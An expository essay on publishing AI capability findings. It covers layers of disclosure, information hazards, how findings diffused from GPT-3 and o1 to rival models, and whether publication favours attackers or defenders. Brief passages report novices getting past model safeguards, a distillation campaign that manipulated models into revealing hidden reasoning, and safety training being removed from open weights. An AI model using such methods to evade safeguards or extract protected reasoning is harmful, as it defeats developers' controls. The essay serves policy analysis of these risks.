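# Publishing AI capability findings and keeping control over how they are used

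## What is published, and what control over its use means

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, distinguishes lending out a tool from giving away information. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers is lending out a tool. It can watch how people use the model, close the accounts of customers who misuse it, and switch off a function that proves harmful. A researcher who publishes a paper is giving away information, and can't take it back from readers or stop them from passing it on.

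AI companies, universities and independent researchers all publish capability findings, which are results about what an AI system can do, or techniques that make a system able to do it. Downstream use is any use others make of a finding after its release. Most publishers want others to use their findings, but many findings are dual-use, meaning they can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. According to Shevlane, AI is dual-use on two levels, because people can use a system directly for harm or modify a system that had only good purposes so that it serves bad ones. A publisher who wants a say over downstream use therefore has to consider what others could turn the release into, as well as what it can do when released.

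### The layers of disclosure

AI research need not be fully open or closed, because a publisher can release some parts and withhold others. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) argues that the benefits and risks depend on the exact combination released. The parts, roughly in order of how much they give others, are the claim that something is possible, the idea behind it, the detailed method, the code, the data and the weights. Hosted access is listed last because it works differently from the others.

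A capability claim can be informative even when published without instructions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared how accurately biology novices answered hard problems relevant to biosecurity when they used large language models (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) and when they used ordinary internet research. Accuracy was about 5% without the models and over 17% with them. The paper reports aggregate results and omits operational detail, so readers learn that the models help, and on which kinds of task, but not how to obtain that help.

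A reader who knows the idea behind a result knows roughly how to achieve it. This is of little use to a beginner, but an experienced team may need nothing more. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, observed of the fission bomb that a suitably prepared developer can figure out the details. The idea does not include the tuning or the record of failed attempts, and recovering those takes time and computing power.

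A detailed method closes part of that gap. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) groups the technical paper with the training code, configuration settings and measurements from the training run as components for replication. Solaiman also rates them a high risk for misuse, since people can adapt them to harmful systems. A reader with the method can try to reproduce the result, given data and a budget. But leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), so a method alone does little to help most readers reproduce the largest systems.

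Code saves readers from having to write a program from a prose description, and it settles points that the description left vague. It may still not run, however. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Release* that code can depend on software libraries that only one organisation has, in which case outsiders can do very little with it. Training data lets outsiders look for bias and error in what a model learned from, or train their own models. The Pile, a dataset of about 1,350 gigabytes, contributed to many later models, including Meta's LLaMA. Anyone who has only the data still needs a training method and the computers to run it.

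Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. Open weights are weights that anyone may download. Releasing them is the largest step in the sequence, because the holder skips the cost of training. The holder usually still lacks the training code and data, and so cannot see how the model was made. Hardware can be an obstacle too. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B locally took at least eight Nvidia H100 processors, worth about $200,000, even with the weights at reduced precision. Renting machines avoids the upfront cost, and small models that imitate DeepSeek's R1 could already run on a personal computer.

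Hosted access lets people use a model without giving them the information behind it. Users can ask questions through a chat page or build products on the model through an API, an interface for other programs. Some hosts also allow fine-tuning, further training on the customer's own examples. Users cannot inspect the weights or keep the model running after the host ends the service. Some information can still get out. Solaiman reports that a testing tool from the research collective EleutherAI let people work out the sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models through the API. Hosted access also depends on the host keeping the weights secure. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model in 2022, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

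### The kinds of control

A publisher with control over use may be able to exclude people, see what users do, revoke access, set conditions that someone will enforce, choose when to release, or stay ahead of those who follow. It can lose one of these powers and keep another. The table shows which powers remain after the publisher makes a layer available to the general public.

| Layer | Exclude users | See what they do | Revoke access | Enforce conditions | Choose the timing | Stay ahead |
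|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | No | No | No | No | Until release | Yes, until others find a way |
| Idea | No | No | No | By custom only | Until release | For a while |
| Detailed method | No | No | No | By custom, or a patent | Until release | Through data and computing power |
| Code | No | No | No | Partly, by licence | Until release | Through data and computing power |
| Data | No | No | No | Partly, by licence | Until release | Through method and computing power |
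| Weights | No | Hardly | No | Partly, by licence | Until release | Only with a better model |
| Hosted access | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | At any time | Yes, while the weights stay secret |

The one power every publisher starts with is choosing when to release, and for most layers, release cannot be reversed. Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, points out that researchers can always release withheld work later, but cannot contain it once it is out.

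A publisher can partly exclude others by giving weights or data only to chosen recipients. This slows the spread, but Solaiman considers it an unreliable technical barrier. Researchers share things within their own circles, and the releasing organisation cannot fully monitor who lends a password or forwards a file.

Developers have almost no way to see what users do with a model once they run it on their own machines. Developers can give a model identifying behaviours, or mark its weights with a distinctive pattern, to make it recognisable later. Bengio and colleagues describe making these marks survive modification as an open problem, and in August 2026 *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still listed tools for tracing harmful models as something researchers need to develop. Revoking access is also nearly impossible. A site such as GitHub or Hugging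 Face, where people share code and models, can take a file down, which stops many casual users but not anyone who has kept a copy. Developers also lose the ability to repair the model, since they cannot make people with copies install a fix.

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) proposes that AI conferences let authors attach conditions to the use of their ideas, such as ruling out autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control. Researchers would then treat it as ethically problematic to cite or build on the work in breach of its conditions. That might well influence academics, but it probably wouldn't influence an arms manufacturer, which needs neither citations nor the goodwill of a conference.

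Shevlane argues that restrictions inside the software need controls on modification to protect them, because a user who can retrain a model can train the restrictions away. Leaving a piece out of the release doesn't separate good uses from bad ones either. Researchers at Microsoft who worried about offensive output from their chatbot DialoGPT released the model in 2019 without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users either got no text at all or found substitute code online and had the full system. Shevlane concludes that no amount of how-to information gives people enough for the good uses but too little for the bad ones.

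The row of yeses for hosted access lists powers that the host holds but may not use well. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices used leading closed-weight models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and 89.6% of those with model access gave no indication of difficulty in getting past the safeguards. This suggests that the models' own refusals were a weak barrier. Because the study was sanctioned, the results are limited evidence of how a host would respond to a suspicious customer over several months.

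Staying ahead is the weakest form of control, since others can still do as they like with whatever is already public. The lead may also be short. Bengio and colleagues put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones in early 2026. Bostrom, writing about military research, argues that if secrets leak faster as the gap widens, a leader who speeds up may not extend the lead, and both sides would just get more destructive weapons sooner.

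### Information hazards

Publication can do harm even when everything published is true. Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. His paper catalogues these hazards but does not estimate how common or serious the harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of knowledge, so it can't be used to decide whether a given paper should be published. The catalogue is useful here because withholding information works against some of the hazards and does little about others.

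A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. The weights of a highly capable model are the nearest AI equivalent. Anyone with a copy can fine-tune the model for harmful work or undo its safety training, and keeping the weights private is a direct remedy.

Privacy of that kind offers much less protection against an idea hazard, where a general idea creates risk even without a detailed specification. Bostrom adds that merely demonstrating that something is possible can make others more likely to replicate it. OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons through intermediate steps before it answers, may be an example. Its weights were closed, but in January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, which Bengio and colleagues say performed comparably on a number of benchmarks. This fits Bostrom's description,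 though it cannot show how much DeepSeek owed to o1's example and how much it would have found anyway.

An attention hazard can arise even from ideas or data that are already public, because somebody who wants to do harm has countless methods to choose from and a warning can point to a promising one. Zhang and colleagues apply the term to their own paper. The models they tested were already available, so the paper gave nobody a new capability, but its measurements gave people a reason to think this method was worth trying. They published it, arguing that concealment would hide a fast-changing risk from the people who have to prepare for it. Bostrom's discussion gives their decision some support. He notes that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices it may infer that the secret is valuable.

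Organisations also learn by copying one another's processes and conduct, and Bostrom calls the risk of this a template hazard. Crootof names several groups that followed OpenAI in limiting their releases in 2019. Among them were the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, which held back the large version of the language model GROVER partly because of OpenAI's argument. Whether such copying is a hazard depends on the practice being copied. Crootof largely welcomed these limits, but also warned that a laboratory might overstate a danger to justify self-serving secrecy, and competitors could copy that just as easily.

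A signalling hazard comes from what a communication conveys about its sender. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) recount in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* that when OpenAI initially withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, one prominent critic suggested the decision was either futile or a disingenuous way to create hype. If enough people see caution as marketing, they will also discount later, sincere warnings.

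### Why open publication is the default

There is nevertheless a strong presumption in favour of publishing. Crootof writes that early leaders of machine learning deliberately created a norm of sharing so that others could evaluate each advance and the field could move forward. Without publication, outsiders have to take a result on trust. Publication also establishes who got a result first, and researchers' careers depend on that credit. It saves effort too, since a group that could never afford to train a large model can adapt an open-weight one to a minority language or to medical note-taking.

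When more people can study a model, somebody is more likely to find its flaws, although Bengio and colleagues caution that this isn't guaranteed. This is perhaps the argument for openness that bears most directly on safety. Whittlestone and Ovadya warn that restriction can also give a few wealthy research groups and nations disproportionate control over AI. They also raise the doubt that restriction achieves much, since another group with enough motivation may develop and release the same technology.

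Whittlestone and Ovadya observed in 2019 that few researchers or laboratories always released fully runnable systems, and that papers often lacked the models, data and source code needed to replicate them easily, frequently for practical or commercial reasons. The norm of open publication therefore applies more to papers than to the materials behind them, and some recent proposals try to make that division deliberate. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) separates transparency about evidence from transparency about capability. A team could show its weights, prompts or test records to vetted replicators without publishing any of them, but then only people who had been approved could check the findings.

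*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) goes further on biology, where openness may help attackers more than defenders. It suggests that researchers should access AI systems doing sensitive work only through monitored cloud services, with identity checks and detailed audits. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), which studies how public posts can influence the sources that AI search tools cite, is less restrictive. It reports quantitative results on the grounds that manipulators can already buy the know-how, while defenders need the numbers to decide what to fix first. The templates for generating the content stay private, and aggregate measurements may be released after a review.

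## How a published finding becomes someone else's working system

A group that wants to build a working system from another group's published capability finding has to learn that the capability is possible, choose an approach, fill in the details that the publisher left out, obtain computing power, data and skilled people, and adapt the result to its own task. Each layer of disclosure shortens a different part of this work. A publisher whose only remaining control is its lead loses that control when another group finishes the work.

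### The steps from paper to use

A capability claim establishes that something can be done, which is most useful to groups that have the money and engineers to do it but have been using them for something else.

Research groups can think of far more approaches than they have the resources to test at full scale. A reader who learns the idea behind a published result knows which approach worked and can skip most of the others.

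A detailed method and working code save other developers time. Training a large model requires choosing many settings, called hyperparameters, such as how much to adjust the model's weights after each batch of examples. A bad choice can waste an expensive run, and published settings give a newcomer values that someone else has already paid to find.

Published data spares others the work of collecting it, but a paper can't supply computers or experienced engineers. A group that has a model's weights or hosted access to it can go straight to adapting it.

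Adapting a published finding can take very little work or a great deal. A company that wants marketing copy may need only a page of instructions to the model. A hospital that wants to sort medical scans needs its own examples, a way to test the results, and staff who will act on them. Publication probably helps the hospital less, since much of the knowledge it needs is specific to it.

### GPT-3 and the models that followed

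OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, in May 2020. It kept the weights private and let others use the model through its own servers. In 2022, Ben Cottier studied what other developers did next in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies for the research organisation Rethink Priorities.

Cottier studied nine models, including GPT-3. Seven were GPT-3-like by his definition, which required a model to predict text and to have used at least 10^23 arithmetic operations in training. The other two were clearly weaker, but he included them for other reasons. He used public documents and interviews or emails with about 30 experts to estimate when each team produced its model, what it cost and how many people it took. He also distinguished replication from incremental research. To replicate a model, a team trains the same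 design from scratch and gets within 2% of the original's performance on the same benchmarks. In incremental research, a team makes a small change to a known method and gets a comparable or better result.

DeepMind, Google's sister company, had a stronger model than GPT-3, called Gopher, in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. Outsiders had to wait until May 2022, 23 months after the paper, for a model about as good as GPT-3 whose weights they could obtain, Meta's OPT-175B. Researchers had to apply for the weights, and Cottier estimated that hundreds to thousands could get approval. OPT-175B's accuracy was about 2% below GPT-3's on average, so it only just counted as a replication.

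DeepMind trained its language model Gopher by December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper. It did not publish its paper on Gopher until December 2021, so anyone relying on published papers would have put the gap at 19 months. Papers are therefore a poor guide to how quickly a finding has spread among well-funded laboratories.

The seven months also don't measure the GPT-3 paper's effect, because others might have reached the same result without it. Cottier guesses that if OpenAI had published neither that paper nor its earlier one on scaling laws (the regular relation between a model's performance and its size, data and computing power), another developer would have made one of the two discoveries about six months later. His 90% confidence interval is one to 18 months.

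Computing power was the main obstacle. The table gives Cottier's estimates for the original and the replication, with 90% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | GPT-3 (May 2020) | OPT-175B (May 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cost of the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| Total computing cost, including trials and failures | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
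| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Part of the saving came from waiting. Meta used a newer Nvidia processor that could be up to six times as efficient as the one behind GPT-3, and it had two more years of published research and free software to draw on. Across these projects, computing cost roughly 16 times as much as salaries, though salaries don't reflect how hard it is to find people who can do this work.

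Money and skill could partly substitute for each other in replicating GPT-3. Cottier thought that only the top three to seven AI laboratories had the staff and machines to do it with about $2 million for computing. With about $10 million, a team could afford more failed runs and would need only about four people with two years of relevant experience between them. The research collective EleutherAI set out to replicate GPT-3 but had neither the budget nor enough donated processors, and got as far as a model with 20 billion weights.

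EleutherAI's project also gives some idea of how much each kind of disclosure helps a replication. The GPT-3 paper listed its hyperparameters, and EleutherAI copied them, which Rethink Priorities estimates saved it about a month. EleutherAI lost about two months because there was no public training code, and about four weeks because it lacked a large enough dataset and the code to prepare one. Meta, which had more engineers, lost only about two weeks for lack of code, so withholding code seems to have slowed the weaker group more. For any group, a full list of hyperparameters would save perhaps 8% of the computing cost of a replication.

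These savings are small beside the effect of publicity, which Cottier ranks as the strongest accelerator, ahead of donated computing power and free training software. Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and machines, but he thinks they lacked the insight that models like GPT-3 would be so useful and that the gains from making them larger would be so predictable. OpenAI had built GPT-3 on the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Three years later, OpenAI's results led Google to train much larger models of that kind. If Cottier is right, OpenAI could have left most of the technical detail out of the GPT-3 paper without slowing its best-funded rivals much.

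Delaying publication does work against rivals like these, since they can't react to a result they haven't heard about. Cottier estimates that OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper four months later than it could have, and that DeepMind held the Gopher paper for nine months. Both developers seem to have wanted, in part, to postpone wide access to a powerful model. Cottier believes both delays slowed the spread significantly, but he didn't estimate precisely how much.

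Once a model's weights were available, using it cost much less than developing it. Cottier calculated that generating 150 million words in a day with BLOOM, an open-weight model about the size of GPT-3 built by a large research collaboration, would take about $240 of computing. The same amount of text from OpenAI's hosted GPT-3 would have cost about $4,000. Even the largest deployment he thought viable would cost only about a fifth as much as developing the model. He therefore recommends that people who want to limit the spread concentrate on development.

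Cottier acknowledges that his estimates are rough. Many of his ranges span a factor of ten, all the cases come from one narrow field, and several of his main conclusions rest more on argument and intuition than on hard evidence. He could count only models that their developers had made public. His research mostly stopped in August 2022, before ChatGPT brought far more money into the field, so the 23-month figure is best treated as historical.

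### From o1 to R1

OpenAI's o1 comes close to a test of what others can do with a claim and an idea. *Learning to reason with LLMs*, the company's announcement of 12 September 2024, reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad at the first attempt, while the earlier GPT-4o solved 12%.

The announcement also named the approach, large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs. OpenAI had used it to improve the model's chain of thought, the intermediate steps it writes before answering. Accuracy rose with more of this training and with more time to think about each question. But the announcement left out the training algorithm, the reward, the data and the size of the model. Users saw only a summary of the chain of thought, and OpenAI gave several reasons for hiding the full version, including competitive advantage.

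A capable rival could learn from this that the approach worked and that spending more on it would bring further gains. Google and DeepMind had lacked similar information before GPT-3. The rival would still have had to find a reward and a training recipe that worked.

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and described its recipe openly. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the team started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a language model the company already had. An experimental version, R1-Zero, learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without anyone writing out examples of good reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey later updated to cover R1, explains that the rewards came from simple rules. Software checked whether an answer matched the known solution, whether code ran correctly, and whether the output had the right format.

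R1-Zero reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and mixed languages. The team therefore started R1's training with a few thousand readable examples and then applied reinforcement learning. Next they had the model generate many answers, kept the best, and trained it further on about 800,000 samples, some from tasks that needed no reasoning. They finished with another round of reinforcement learning to make it more helpful and less harmful. This description gave other developers much of the information that OpenAI had kept to itself.

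The whole interval was about four months. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis based on the WeirdML benchmark, describes R1 as the first really capable open reasoning model, though it still had not caught up with closed models. According to the same analysis, open developers had needed more than a year to match GPT-4.

DeepSeek could move quickly because it had already trained its base model, DeepSeek-V3, which took most of the computation. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, estimates that training V3 took 3.3 × 10^24 operations and training the May 2025 version of R1 took 4.0 × 10^24. If the R1 figure includes the base model, as seems likely, training the model to reason added only about a fifth. A developer without such a base model would have needed much longer to build a reasoning model after the same announcement.

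However much o1's example helped DeepSeek, keeping the method secret gave OpenAI only about four months before DeepSeek released a reasoning model of roughly the same kind that anyone could download.

### The open-weight lag

The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones shows roughly how long a developer stays ahead of people who cannot train a large model themselves. Epoch AI found that this lag averaged four months from 1 January to 28 May 2026. Its earlier study, which covered January 2023 to October 2025, found a lag of three months.

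Epoch combines many benchmarks into one capability score. For each day, it took the best open-weight model then available and looked back for the last date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results and applied a generous test, counting the open model as level if it scored higher at least 5% of the time. If the open model had to have the higher score outright, the lag would be six months.

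Other measures produce similar estimates. Tom's Hardware reports in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* that Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, estimated the lag at 4.4 months in September 2026 by comparing the length of the tasks that models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its figure is close to Epoch's.

The lag between open-weight and closed models changes daily, so a figure for a single day can mislead. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model matched a closed one that was 64 days old. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. Raschka's figure for R1 at its release is 130 days.

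The true lag may be longer. Closed developers don't always release their best models, so the public frontier may be behind the real one. Open-weight models also tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. *How far behind are open models* compares the two kinds of test and concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though its data are imperfect.

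The lag also depends on the skill. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applies a version of Epoch's index to computer security and finds a lag of 6-7 months, longer than the general average. A developer worried about hacking should probably plan around the longer figure.

Hardware requirements also lengthen the lag. One widely used program for running Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, needs at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 processors. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single processor scored 23 below. Someone with one machine is therefore more than four months behind, unless they rent more.

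None of these figures isolates the effect of publication. An open-weight model might catch up because its developers read relevant papers, had the same ideas independently, or copied a closed model's outputs.

### Routes that need no publication

Independent discovery is common when several laboratories work on the same problems with similar tools. Cottier doubts that it contributed significantly to the spread of GPT-3-like models, but only because publication came first. He guesses that independent discovery would otherwise have taken six months.

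People also take knowledge with them when they change employers, including knowledge of what failed, which papers usually leave out. Geoffrey Irving, who is listed last on the Gopher paper, moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, seven months before the GPT-3 paper came out. By his account, colleagues at DeepMind began to scale up language models soon after he arrived, and GPT-3 then added an organisational push. So when the GPT-3 paper came out, DeepMind already had a project under way and at least one person who had worked at OpenAI.

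Someone who steals a model's weights doesn't have to train the model. Cottier left leaks and espionage out of his study because they didn't seem to have mattered up to then. That is weak evidence that they hadn't, since a successful thief has good reason to keep quiet. The incentive to steal has also grown, because leading models now cost far more to train than GPT-3 did.

In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a strong model, collects the answers, and trains another model on them, so that the second model gains part of the first one's capability. The developer needs access to the strong model's outputs, but doesn't need any published account of how it works. The developer also needs a reasonable base model and the computing power to train it. Answers that include the reasoning are more useful than bare results because they show how to reach the result, so a model's host has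 a strong commercial reason to hide the chain of thought.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (30 September 2026) describes an attempt to extract the reasoning that OpenAI hides from users of its models. The operators manipulated their exchanges with the models to try to make them reproduce this reasoning, without breaking into OpenAI's systems.

The activity began at low volume on 1 July and peaked on 24 and 25 July, when OpenAI logged about 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* adds that OpenAI later found more than 15,000 users with similar prompts and had shut the campaign down by 28 July. OpenAI believes that people associated with Moonshot AI formed the core of the group, but isn't sure that everyone involved belonged to it.

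Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* points out that OpenAI has not disclosed how often the attempts worked. It is also unclear what Moonshot gained. In July, Moonshot denied that distillation had produced its Kimi K3 model. K3 came out on 16 July, more than a week before the peak, so the heaviest traffic can't have contributed to the model as first released. Nearly all these figures come from OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in the matter. Xataka (2026), a Spanish technology site, notes that restricted access protects a competitive lead as well as safety.

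Anthropic has made a complaint similar to OpenAI's. In September 2026 it reported that Moonshot had sent it almost 300,000 customer requests in ten days through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts. It also accused Moonshot of extracting hidden reasoning from Anthropic's models.

These cases weaken one of the advantages of hosted access. OpenAI could close accounts and fix the weakness, but it can't recall outputs that someone has already saved, and a competitor can keep training on them after losing its accounts.

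### Adding up the routes

A publisher considering withholding a finding wants to know how much longer others would take to build a working system without the paper. A simple model with invented numbers shows how to estimate this and where the estimate can go wrong.

Suppose one rival could get the finding from the publication, by discovering it independently, or through leakage, which here includes staff moves, theft and distillation. In this example, each route has a constant yearly rate, meaning the average number of times it would deliver the finding in a year. The rates are 0.6 for publication, 0.3 for independent discovery and 0.2 for leakage. If the routes operate independently, the rates add up, and the mean wait until the rival first gets the finding is one divided by their total, in years.

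With publication, the total rate is 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.1 a year, and the mean wait is 1 ÷ 1.1 = 0.91 years, or about 11 months. Without publication, the total rate falls to 0.5 a year and the mean wait rises to two years. Withholding the paper therefore delays the rival by about 13 months on average, but the rival still has a 39% chance of having the finding within a year, down from 67% with publication.

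The sum assumes that withholding the paper does not change the other two rates, but the history of GPT-3 is a reason to doubt that. If publicity prompts rivals to look, complete silence might cut the rate of independent discovery from 0.3 to 0.1. The total rate without publication would then be 0.3 and the mean wait would be over three years, so withholding the paper would cause a much longer delay than it first seemed to.

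Withholding the method could also delay rivals by much less. A rival who knows that something valuable exists but can't read how it works has more reason to hire away staff, steal the weights or distil the model. If leakage rose from 0.2 to 0.5 and discovery stayed at 0.3, the total would be 0.8 and the mean wait 15 months. Withholding would then add only about four months. This is closer to the situation of a developer who announces a result but hides the method, as OpenAI did with o1.

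All the routes may also run into the same obstacle. Suppose the rival can't get enough computing power for three years. By then, the chance that it has learned the finding is 96% if the publisher released it and 78% if not. In most cases, the paper would not change when the rival has a working system.

The example concerns one rival, but publishers usually have many. If ten groups worked independently without publication, each at a rate of 0.5 per year, the first would reach the finding after about two and a half months on average, though any particular group would still take two years on average. Cottier's six-month figure for GPT-3 is likewise for the fastest developer, and most would have taken much longer.

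## Whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more

Withholding a finding delays both the people who would misuse it and those who would work on protections. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out the factors that determine which side gains more from publication. The term "offence-defence balance" comes from international relations, where scholars use it to compare how easy it is to attack and to defend with a given weapon. Shevlane and Dafoe apply it to knowledge and consider only whether publication increases or reduces the harm from deliberate misuse.

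### The factors on each side

Publication gives attackers little if they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, a factor Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession. Attackers might make the discovery independently or learn it from other attackers. One capable group can supply many others that could never have made the discovery themselves.

Some attackers will never read the research or won't understand it. Those who do may still need money, equipment and other skills to apply it, unless the publication contains everything the attack requires. Defensive research can also help attackers, for example if they study a detector to learn how to evade it.

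The same two factors apply to defenders. A company that already knows about a threat learns nothing from a warning about it. A warning helps more when a system has many hidden weaknesses and the publication identifies one of them.

Defenders then have to turn the knowledge into protection. This depends partly on how many more people would work on a solution because of the publication. A solution may not be possible if the weakness is fundamental to the system, if nobody can detect the attack, or if the attack would overwhelm any defence. The solution also has to reach everyone at risk. The owner of a website can change its code once for all its users, but replacing insecure locks means going from building to building.

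These factors matter more when the potential harm is greater, whether they favor attackers or defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe don't weight the factors, so two people could agree on each one and still disagree about whether to publish.

### The Goldilocks zone

The attackers who gain most from a publication are capable enough to use the finding but not to discover it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the Goldilocks zone.

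Who gains from a publication depends on the kind of knowledge it contains. Even very strong groups gain from reading about an idea that only a handful of the world's best scientists could have had. A program that takes no skill to run also helps people with hardly any expertise.

An intelligence agency might learn a lot from an original idea but gain little from the code, since its engineers could write their own version from the paper. Code is more useful to less skilled groups. A model's weights are most useful to people who can't afford to train the model, so the effect of releasing them depends on how much the training cost.

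A publisher who releases the paper but holds back the code and weights mainly denies them to weaker attackers. That may be worthwhile, since weaker attackers probably outnumber stronger ones. But it also denies them to weaker defenders, such as a local newspaper that, unlike Facebook, could not rebuild a model from the paper. The protection may also be temporary, because a paper without code often prompts others to write it.

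### The comparison with software flaws

Researchers who find a flaw in software usually tell its maker first and the public later. Shevlane and Dafoe think that this kind of disclosure often helps defenders more than attackers. Attackers may well find the flaw themselves, since finding one is normally easier than making a scientific discovery. The maker can often write a fix within weeks. The fix removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users.

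Few other fields can fix a flaw as easily as software can be patched. In 2003 a computer security researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. He acknowledged that there was no simple and fully effective remedy short of giving up the master-key system, and locksmiths called him irresponsible for publishing. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, because a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone defend against nuclear weapons.

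AI researchers nevertheless borrowed the language of computer security in 2019, when they argued about whether to release models that could write convincing text. OpenAI, for example, called its gradual release of GPT-2 an experiment in responsible disclosure.

Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that the comparison with computer security held, because AI can imitate people and so exploit social habits. In one case they cite, criminals used generated speech to impersonate a company's chief executive by phone. The attack worked because people treat a familiar voice as strong evidence of who is speaking, a habit that is hard to change because it is useful and widespread. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would be bad for security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

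### The case made by those who published

Some researchers who released text generators in 2019 thought openness was safer. A University of Washington team designed one generator, Grover, to write fake news so that they could study how to detect it. The team published the code and the smaller models, and gave the largest to more than 30 research groups that applied for it.

Rowan Zellers, a doctoral student on the team, explained the decision in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*. He thought the immediate danger was small because Grover could not write a whole article as well as a person, and a propagandist would need a lot of human labour to keep its output consistent with the intended message. Withholding it would not stop a serious adversary, since the largest version cost only $35,000 to train. But defenders needed a strong generator to test their systems against.

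*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019), which introduced Grover, reports that the model could also detect its own articles. With some further training, it distinguished them from human ones with 92-97% accuracy, depending on what the researchers assumed about the adversary, compared with 73% for the best earlier detectors. This is good evidence that defenders gained something from the release.

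But the same paper reports that people found Grover's disinformation more trustworthy than disinformation written by humans. The detector therefore protects readers only if somebody runs it on what they read. Releasing the model also lets attackers run the detector and discard every article it flags. When the Grover team tried this, the remaining articles were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them first.

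Salesforce went further and released the full weights of CTRL, a language model that users could steer by topic and style. Its chief scientist, Richard Socher, had at first criticised OpenAI's caution over GPT-2, arguing that such models were not dangerous. By the time Salesforce published *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation*, he accepted that they were dangerous, but argued that researchers needed access to the tools to guard against misuse, as they do in information security.

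Salesforce did take precautions. *CTRL* (2019), the accompanying paper, describes a review by outside experts and an exercise in imagining malicious uses. The company also published a code of conduct, which it acknowledged had no legal force, and asked users to email it about how they were using the model. The emails might have taught Salesforce something about honest users, but propagandists were very unlikely to report what they were doing.

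CTRL also undermined part of Zellers's argument because it showed that text generators were becoming easier to keep to an intended message. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore recommend judging the line of research a paper contributes to, including the models likely to follow, which may not have the same weaknesses.

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, set out to show that withholding GPT-2 was futile. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, reports that the two replicated many of GPT-2's results with no previous experience of language modelling and about $50,000 worth of computing donated by Google. They inferred that an overwhelming number of others could do the same, and released their model's weights.

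However, they had adapted Grover's code and kept most of its settings. Their project shows how easy it was to replicate GPT-2 after another team had published a similar model. An attacker who had only OpenAI's paper would probably have found it harder. Each release in 2019 made the next one easier, so the claim that withholding was futile became more accurate over time.

### Whether someone else will publish it anyway

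Shevlane and Dafoe exclude from their framework the common argument that a paper makes no difference because another group will soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

Repeating the earlier calculation of waiting times with new invented numbers shows why the two questions can have different answers. Suppose that ten groups would each publish the same finding at a rate of 0.5 a year, and that attackers would discover it themselves at that rate too. The rates add up to 5.5 a year, so attackers wait 66 days on average. If one group withholds its paper, the average wait rises to 73 days. Each group can therefore truthfully say that withholding its own paper would delay attackers by only a week. But if all ten withhold, attackers wait two years on average.

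The rule has an effect even if some groups don't follow it. If nine groups withhold and one publishes, attackers still wait a year on average. If three publish, they wait six months.

This seems a good reason to adopt a shared rule, but it doesn't fully settle what a researcher should do today. One group can't make the other nine comply, and if they publish, withholding still gains only a week. The group might withhold anyway to help establish the rule, but then it is relying on its influence over other researchers. The question also doesn't always favour secrecy, since a researcher might want the whole field to publish results that defenders need.

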